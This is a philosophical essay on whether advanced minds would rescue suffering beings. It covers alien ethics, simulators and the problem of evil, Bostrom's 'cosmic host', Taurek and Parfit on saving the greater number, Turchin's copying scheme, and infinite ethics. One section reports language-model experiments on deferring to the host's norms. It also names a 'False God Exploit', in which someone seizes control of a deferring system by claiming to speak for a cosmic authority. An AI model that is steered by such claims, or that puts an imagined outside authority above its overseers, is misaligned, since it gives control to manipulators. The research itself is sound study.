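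If Mulgan is right, advanced minds converge on moral truth, as Murcko imagined, but that truth includes no duty to rescue anyone. Civilisations that cared only about suffering would be harder to detect from a distance than ones that wanted to maximise happiness, since they would not need to fill empty planets. But they would still have had a reason to visit Earth. Mulgan calls his conclusions very speculative, and they depend on scientists first discovering life that began independently elsewhere. Until then, we can explain the silence by supposing that the galaxy is empty, without any theory of alien ethics.

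### Whether advanced minds would be compassionate

Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, argue that any intelligent beings we detect will probably be morally superior to us, meaning that they reason about morality and always act on their conclusions. Earth-like planets are typically about two billion years older than Earth, so their inhabitants have probably had longer to become wise. The civilisations that last will also be those that can control their aggression, since the others will sooner or later destroy themselves with their own technology.

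An invented example shows how strong such a filter could be. Suppose a tenth of civilisations are morally superior, and half of these survive a dangerous period but only 5% of the others do. Superior civilisations then make up 53% of the survivors. After a second period of equal danger, they make up 92%.

However, the filter favours whatever prevents self-destruction, which need not be compassion for outsiders. Humans have avoided nuclear war since 1945 while greatly expanding factory farming. A civilisation under one unchallenged ruler might also survive without any moral improvement.

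Baum and colleagues give similar reasons to expect aliens to be cooperative. Aggressive civilisations may not last, and those that live sustainably have less need of other planets' resources. These are reasons to think that aliens would not attack us, which is a much weaker claim than that they would help. Baum and colleagues also distinguish selfish civilisations from universalist ones, which value the same thing equally wherever it occurs. A universalist civilisation might still do nothing about suffering if it valued life or knowledge instead.

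Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, considers how a sentient, superintelligent machine might judge humans, and compares its arrival to that of an alien fleet. He proposes eight principles that such a mind might hold or follow, and stresses that he has no empirical evidence for them. One is that beings become more moral as they become more conscious. Van Belle has low confidence in this principle, because power can corrupt and a machine could become powerful without becoming more conscious. He has high confidence that superior minds would put their own needs above those of lesser beings.

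He is also confident in a reason for kindness that he calls "recurprocity". A superior mind may treat weaker beings well in the hope that its own, more powerful successors will treat it the same way. This could motivate a rescuer that felt no sympathy. But the hope is reasonable only if the successors are likely to follow the same rule.

Van Belle also expects superior minds to vary more in their morality than humans do, for better and for worse. If so, it is harder to explain why no one has rescued Earth, since one exceptionally compassionate civilisation would have been enough.

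Tomasik doubts that intelligence makes a mind act well, and his doubt seems better supported than the opposite hope. If Ćirković and Katić are right that it does, and highly intelligent beings have had Earth within reach, their absence counts against the duty of rescue, because they would have understood it better than we do and decided not to act. Pearce can avoid this conclusion because he thinks no such beings were there to make that decision.

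### Simulators and the problem of evil

Theologians face a similar puzzle about why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good god does not prevent suffering. *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) applies this puzzle to the idea that we live in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Facal argues that people have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of being, and that simulators would probably extend it to those they simulate. He concludes that the suffering in our world makes it less likely that anyone is simulating us.

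Facal thinks natural evils, such as the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, are especially hard to explain. One common defence of God is that people cannot be free unless they can do wrong, but nobody's choice caused the earthquake.

His argument also works only if nearly all simulators are compassionate. He quotes an estimate by the philosopher David Chalmers that a tenth of civilisations might each create 1,000 simulated populations, which would then outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to one. Even if moral concern stopped 99% of these simulators, there would still be as many simulated populations as unsimulated ones.

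Bostrom suggests that a god who cared about us might not intervene because it wants to leave room for human free will, and that a caring simulator might not because interference would defeat the simulation's purpose. He compares such beings to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. These reasons might explain why a powerful being would not control human choices, but they hardly explain why it would let larvae eat a fawn.

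The parallel is closest for simulators, who made the world and can reach every part of it. Alien civilisations did not make Earth and may never have heard of it, so suffering on Earth is weaker evidence against their existence or kindness.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom thinks that powerful agents probably exist somewhere. He calls them the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences or agreements "dominate at the largest scale", and they could include galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, simulators or gods. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, but Bostrom considers it far from certain that the part we can observe contains any besides our own. A host could therefore exist without ever having been able to reach Earth, and hearing nothing from it would be no evidence against its existence.

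The members of the host may share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. They could develop these through contact, or by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. A civilisation that becomes able to act across the cosmos would then be a newcomer to an existing order, and Bostrom thinks it should approach that order with humility.

His prudential reason is that stronger agents may treat a newcomer according to how it behaves. He also gives three possible moral reasons:

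- **Cosmic norms may be part of what morality is.** In that case, breaking them would be wrong in itself.
- **Ordinary morality may require deference.** If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a passenger should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to close it. A guest should likewise follow the rules of the house, and an immigrant should obey laws that seem mildly harmful.
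- **The host may know better.** If there are objective moral truths, humans have little reason to think themselves better at finding them than much more capable minds.

### What deference would mean for a rescuer

Suppose a newcomer finds a planet of suffering animals and could rescue them without help. Bostrom warns that third parties who meddle clumsily in a conflict can do harm. His argument gives the newcomer reason to find out whether others have agreed on a rule for such cases, and to start with help that can later be reversed.

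The reasons for deference do not justify obeying every rule. A guest should take off his shoes if his host asks him to, but if a child is dying, he may call an ambulance even if the host has forbidden him to use the telephone. Bostrom's immigrant obeys mildly harmful laws, but leaving a planet in agony is a much greater harm. The claim that the host knows better assumes that the host is wise about ethics as well as powerful, which is as uncertain as whether advanced minds are compassionate. The threat of punishment might excuse a newcomer for staying away without making it right.

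If morality consists of cosmic norms, it matters a great deal who helps to make them. Bostrom mentions several ways the host might count votes, including one vote for each civilisation or for each joule of energy. Animals without a civilisation would have no vote under either. He says newcomers should not insist on whichever system seems fairest to them. But a norm made without regard for its victims would have the same fault as Gauthier's morality of mutual benefit, which protects only those with something to offer.

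A newcomer that does not know the norms also has no obvious reason to assume that they forbid rescue, and they might even require it. If members of the host could easily have reached the planet but left it alone, that is some evidence of a norm against interfering. If they could not reach it, they may be hoping somebody else will help. Bostrom argues that the host may want humans to build a cooperative superintelligence because this would give the host influence in a region it cannot reach. The host could value a local rescuer for the same reason.

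Bostrom tentatively suggests that delays in helping those now alive on Earth are comparatively unimportant to the host. A few decades hardly change the total welfare of all the animals that have ever lived, though they matter greatly to the animals alive during them.

### Criticism of the host, and tests on language models

Bostrom's argument assumes that advanced minds reason alike enough to predict one another, that they care about what happens in places they do not control, and that a newcomer could discover their norms. Minds that evolved or were built in very different conditions might share nothing that could support an agreement, and some might hide or lose interest in the outside world. A rule that weaker civilisations follow only because stronger ones can enforce it also looks more like domination than a norm, and gives them little moral reason to obey.

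*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (March 2026) reports further criticisms from experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. One, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was that deference to aliens and deference to simulators would need different justifications. This seems right, since simulators would have made our world and could end it, whereas aliens would only be our neighbours. Another, from Google's Gemini, was the "False God Exploit", in which a person might gain control of a system that defers to a cosmic authority by convincing it that he speaks for that authority.

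The experiments mainly tested how models choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. The models answered 30 invented dilemmas drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, first without special instructions and then with a "constitution", a set of written principles that assumed a 90% chance that the host exists. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the host, shaped the principles.

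Without the constitution, few models sided with the host. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 18% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7%. Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and OpenAI's GPT models favoured reducing suffering. The constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 17 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only three. Models usually answered each of the 30 dilemmas three times, so three points is about three answers.

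Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could share. This suggests that it was responding to more than the references to aliens and simulations. But that version also left out a rule that prioritised preventing severe suffering, which may explain part of the change.

In one dilemma, where trillions of simulated beings were suffering intensely, the constitution made several models less likely to side with the host. It required them to cooperate with the host but to put preventing severe harm first, and they followed the second instruction. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 argued that tolerating such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation, because agents elsewhere might adopt the same policy.

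These results are poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* acknowledges that the answers may reflect familiar patterns from science fiction instead of reasoning. Companies have since released newer models, and even Gemini 3 Pro's immediate successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less likely to side with the host.

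## Those who will not be saved

Even an agent that could cross the galaxy would leave some beings to suffer. If two planets needed help at once, it might reach only one in time. Many victims died before it existed, and if the universe is infinite, nearly all the others live beyond its reach.

### Whether to save the greater number

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects the widely held view that an agent able to save either of two groups should save the larger one. He imagines owning a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the others needs only a fifth. Taurek would flip a coin if all six were strangers, to give everyone an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty others.

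Taurek's main argument is that losses to different people do not add up. Anyone who says that five deaths are worse than one should be able to say for whom they are worse. Each person who died would lose one life, and nobody would lose five. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than a sixth of equal value, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose.

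Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he would do no wrong by taking it himself. Taurek concludes that any other owner may give it to David, since it can't be wrong to care as much about David's welfare as David does.

Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission to keep the drug is personal. David may keep it because he would die without it, whereas a stranger who held the drug would lose nothing by giving it to the five. Parfit takes Taurek to believe that people may also refuse to bear a minor pain to spare a stranger agony. If third parties had the same permission, they could relieve one person's minor pain and leave another person in agony. A cosmic rescuer could then cure headaches on one planet and leave the inhabitants of another to burn.

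Parfit also defends adding up suffering. Fifty headaches in one person's life can involve more suffering than a single migraine, even though no single headache hurts as much. He thinks the same is true if fifty people have one headache each. C. S. Lewis had denied this, arguing that nobody feels the combined pain. Parfit answers that nobody feels all the pains of a lifetime at once either, yet two days of pain plainly involve more suffering than one.

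Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. This might happen with overlapping groups. If a rescuer would flip a coin between David and the five, and also between David and four of the five, it seems to regard saving David as equal to saving five and to saving four. But it cannot regard saving all five as equal to saving only four of them, because that would abandon someone for nothing. Taurek could say that the outcomes are incomparable rather than equal, though he admits that it is not obvious how his view handles overlapping groups.

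Fairness may still matter. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that in a choice between saving, say, 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, giving everyone a chance may matter more than saving one extra life, but it denies that we should always toss a coin. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives each group a chance proportional to its size.

| Rule | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number saved |
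|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |

If an agent can save only one of two planets, one with a billion victims and the other with a thousand, flipping a coin would rescue about 500 million fewer victims on average than choosing the billion. Fairness to the thousand does not seem to justify that loss.

### The ship and the two islands

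Taurek accepts that some rescuers have a duty to save the greater number. In his example, a volcano threatens an island, and the captain of the only evacuation ship is midway between a crowd in the north and a handful of people in the south. The islanders may have agreed in advance to save as many as possible. If 900 of the 1,000 islanders will be in the north and nobody knows who they will be, going north gives each islander a 90% chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives each 50%, so everyone has a reason to agree. But people who always live in the south would gain nothing from this policy, and Taurek thinks they could fairly reject it.

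Taurek ends with islanders who own a ship and offer to help a poorer island nearby. Most people would send the ship to the more crowded end of the poorer island first, and he doubts that this shows equal concern for everyone there. Cosmic rescue is similar because the victims own no share in the rescuer's ships and have not agreed to any policy.

Rawls's choosers, not knowing which planet they would be born on, would still prefer a rescuer that saved the greater number, because this would improve their own chances of being saved. Taurek could object that nobody has ever been in that position, so nobody has consented. But we imagine the choice to find out what impartial concern requires, so it does not matter that nobody has actually made it.

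### Whom to save first

People who give priority to suffering may disagree about whom to rescue first, for example if a ship can help only one of three planets.

| Planet | Inhabitants | Yearly suffering of each | Total a year | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 100 years |
| Crowded | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 years |
| Tormented | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 years |

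A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering would normally choose the crowded planet. The near planet would be better only if the suffering on all three planets were due to end within about 10,500 years of launch, because arriving earlier would then make up for the smaller population. Otherwise nearness matters only for the practical reasons Singer allowed.

Under a threshold view, the ship should go to the tormented planet if a score of 100 is beyond the threshold and a score of 50 is not. It should also go there under a rule that puts the worst off first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* observes that preventing intense suffering is the top priority of several plausible moral views and a high priority of many others. A rescuer that is unsure which theory is correct therefore has some reason to help the tormented planet first.

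The strictest version of the worst-off rule, which philosophers call maximin, ranks outcomes only by how badly off the worst-off individual is. If there were two tormented planets and the ship could save only one, someone would still be suffering at 100 whatever the crew did, so maximin would give the crew no reason to save either. Richard Ryder's refusal to add up suffering across individuals leads to the same problem. The obvious remedy is to help as many of the worst off as possible, but then the number of sufferers matters, at least among those who suffer equally.

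The worst-off rule also needs a time period. Parfit imagines many people who were in agony yesterday and one person who had only a minor pain. Today we can save the one from a day of agony or each of the many from a day of minor pain. If we consider only today, the one is worst off. Over both days, if we help the many, he has one day of agony and one of minor pain, and if we help him, so does each of them. Parfit thinks we should consider how each whole life goes, so the rule does not favour the one.

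### Whether those passed over keep a claim

Taurek thinks the owner of the drug wrongs nobody, whichever way the coin falls, because none of the six has a right to it. But people can have a claim in the weaker sense that they need help, without having a right to a particular person's property. David needs the drug just as much after the owner gives it to the others. If more arrives in time, the owner has the same reason to save him as before. A rescuer that chooses one planet over another should likewise go back for the second when it can.

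On Parfit's view, past suffering strengthens a claim to relief. Suppose a rescuer leaves a prisoner in agony for ten years while helping others, and can then free either him or someone whose agony is just as bad but began yesterday. On this view, the rescuer should free the prisoner.

This does not apply to a planet of short-lived animals. When the rescuer returns after 10,000 years, the animals it passed over will be long dead, and those alive then will have suffered no longer than similar animals elsewhere.

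### Turchin's cure for past suffering

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin, who writes about life extension, proposes a way for a benevolent superintelligence to relieve suffering that is already over, though this seems impossible. Turchin recalls hearing the screams of a girl trapped in a burning flat and asks what anyone could do about such pain after the event.

His proposal relies on "indexical uncertainty", which means not knowing which of several copies of oneself one is. It treats a life as a chain of observer-moments, or single moments of experience, and works as follows:

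1. A person is in agony at a certain moment.
2. The superintelligence, perhaps millions of years later, creates 1,000 versions of her next moment. In each, she remembers the agony, but it has stopped or greatly eased.
3. Her agony now has 1,001 continuations, of which only the original is bad. If she is equally likely to find herself in any of them, her chance of escape is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.
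4. The superintelligence gives each copy an increasingly happy life, and merges some of the copies to save computing power.
5. It does the same for every later moment of agony in the original life.

*N* good copies leave a chance of 1 in *N* + 1 that the pain continues. Even one copy at each step would be enough if the superintelligence kept repeating the process, because the chance of remaining in the original life would halve each time, falling to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. If the agony would otherwise last ten minutes and each step took a second, the person should expect, on average, about one more second of pain after the first instead of 599.

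### What the cure assumes

Turchin's proposal requires a theory of personal identity in which a later experience belongs to a person if it includes the right memories, even if a computer produces it in another galaxy and nothing physically connects it to that person's brain. The proposal also relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers they might be. It further requires each digital copy to count for as much as the living person did.

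The superintelligence also needs enough computing power. It has no record of most of the dead, so Turchin suggests that it generate minds at random until it has covered every possible one. If 1,000 yes-or-no facts were enough to specify a mind, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible minds, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Specifying a human mind would take far more facts. Turchin therefore supposes that everything possible exists and that superintelligences in different universes each do a randomly chosen part of the work, so that together they complete it without communicating.

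To reduce the work, he proposes saving people only from unbearable pain and making copies every couple of seconds rather than at every moment. He also has to assume that benevolent superintelligences far outnumber malevolent ones, because malevolent ones could use the same method to move people from comfort to torment.

Turchin suggests that someone in agony might give the method a 10–50% chance of working. This seems much too high for a plan that requires so many disputed assumptions to all be true.

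### Why the original suffering remains

In the first version of Turchin's plan, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the superintelligence copied the moment of agony before easing the pain. He admitted this would multiply the suffering by about 1,000, and tried to excuse it by arguing that a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable. One reader replied that a method of preventing extreme suffering has probably gone wrong if it requires simulating huge numbers of people in agony. Turchin then changed the plan to begin with the next, painless moment. He also hopes the relief of escaping agony would add a great deal of happiness to the universe.

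The amendment avoids creating new agony but does not undo past agony. Another reader objected that the person who suffered still suffered, and that a superintelligence trying to increase happiness could create happy people who resembled nobody in particular. Turchin concedes that his plan cannot reduce the number of moments of suffering, but he believes it still gives each sufferer a way out.

This reply makes it sound as if no one experiences the painful continuation. But if memory is enough to make the 1,000 comfortable copies the same person as the woman in the fire, it is also enough to make the woman still in the fire a second later that same person. The copies lower the proportion of her continuations that are painful, but she still feels the remaining 599 seconds of pain, just as she would have without them.

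If reducing the proportion of a victim's copies who suffer were enough, a torturer could make his cruelty almost harmless by copying his victim into 1,000 comfortable rooms. Few people would accept this as a defence. A negative utilitarian has even less reason to support Turchin's plan, since it prevents no suffering and might use most of the resources in the observable universe, which could otherwise help living victims.

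Turchin also considers sending a tiny robot through a wormhole into the past, where copies of it would hide in people's brains and switch off unbearable pain. He accepts that this would probably save people in a world similar to ours and leave our own past unchanged.

### Why an infinite total does not change

Turchin's multiverse is speculative, but cosmologists take seriously the possibility that ordinary space is infinite. If it is, and conditions elsewhere are broadly like those here, it may contain infinitely many suffering beings. Nick Bostrom explains in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) why this is a problem for people who judge acts by the total good and bad in the world.

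If there were an endless row of planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with one unit of suffering, a rescuer who freed the first million would not reduce the total. We can pair planet 1,000,001 with planet 1, planet 1,000,002 with planet 2, and so on, so that every planet in the original row has a partner among those not yet freed. The rescue therefore leaves the same infinite total as before. Freeing every second planet would not change it either.

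An agent starting from Earth can affect only a finite part of the universe, and in a limited time can make only a finite difference there. If the universe as a whole contains infinite suffering, many theories of value then seem to imply that no available option is better than any other, a problem Tarsney and Wilkinson call "infinitarian paralysis" in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022). Someone who thinks rescue becomes more urgent as total suffering grows would therefore find it extremely urgent if a trillion planets contained suffering, but seemingly pointless if infinitely many did.

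Other reasons for rescue remain. Singer's passer-by has a reason to save the child even if doing so does not improve the universe's total. Taurek's question, "Worse for whom?", can be answered here: drowning is worse for the child, however many others drown elsewhere. But concern for each individual separately does not explain why a rescuer should free two planets rather than one. Maximin does not explain it either, since in an infinite universe there may always be someone out of reach who is at least as badly off as anyone the rescuer could save.

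### Comparing outcomes region by region

One solution is to compare outcomes within a limited region and then expand it. If one outcome moves ahead at some point and stays ahead however large the region becomes, it counts as better. By this test, freeing planets 3 and 4 in the endless row is better than freeing neither, because every region that includes them then contains less suffering.

| Planets counted | Total without rescue | Total with rescue | Difference |
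|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| First 4 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| First 1,000 | −1,000 | −998 | +2 |
| First million | −1,000,000 | −999,998 | +2 |

Once the region includes both planets, the rescue is ahead by two and always stays two ahead. The planets can be counted in any order, as long as the region eventually includes every one.

The order does matter when outcomes differ in infinitely many places. Suppose there are infinitely many happy planets, worth +1 each, and infinitely many miserable ones, worth −1 each. If they stand in a repeating pattern of two happy planets and one miserable one, the total rises by one with every three planets. If the same planets are rearranged so that each happy one comes before two miserable ones, the total falls by one with every three. The method ranks the first arrangement far above the second, even though rearranging the planets makes nobody's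 life better or worse.

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* acknowledges that this approach gives moral weight to location. This is a serious problem for defenders of cosmic rescue, who argue that a victim's location does not affect how much its suffering matters.

A more confident comment on *on infinite ethics* draws on the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes to argue that infinities make sense only as the limits of finite processes, and that the paradoxes disappear once someone specifies the process. But each arrangement of the rows of happy and miserable planets specifies a process exactly, and the arrangements give opposite results. We cannot use mathematics to decide which one to use for judging the lives involved.

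### Counting only what one causes

Another solution, which Bostrom also discusses, is for agents to consider only the difference they make. Freeing planets 3 and 4 causes two units of relief, so the rescuer should do it. The rescuer can ignore suffering that would occur whatever it did, and does not need to rank infinite totals or choose an order of counting.

The drawback is that an act can be right without increasing the total value in the world. Someone who thinks morality is about producing the best possible world will find this hard to accept, but it is less of a problem for someone who starts from a duty to help.

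The two solutions agree when effects are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that, under many ways of extending ordinary theories to infinite worlds, if we can affect, or predictably affect, only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. Rescuing a trillion accessible victims would then be just as urgent in an infinite universe as in a finite one.

The difficulty returns if an agent might have infinite effects. In some models where dark energy changes over time, there is no limit to the number of galaxies the agent could eventually reach. An infinite universe might also contain infinitely many agents exactly like it, all making the same choice. If the agent treated its decision as settling theirs too, as some decision theorists recommend, even a small rescue would have infinite effects.

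Suppose an agent can either relieve a trillion beings for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of relieving infinitely many. Any positive chance of an infinite benefit has infinite expected value, so an agent that maximises expected value would abandon the trillion. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider the problems created by such improbable scenarios unresolved. An agent could ignore chances below some tiny probability, but it would have to choose the cut-off, and a slight change in the odds could then decide whether a trillion victims receive help.
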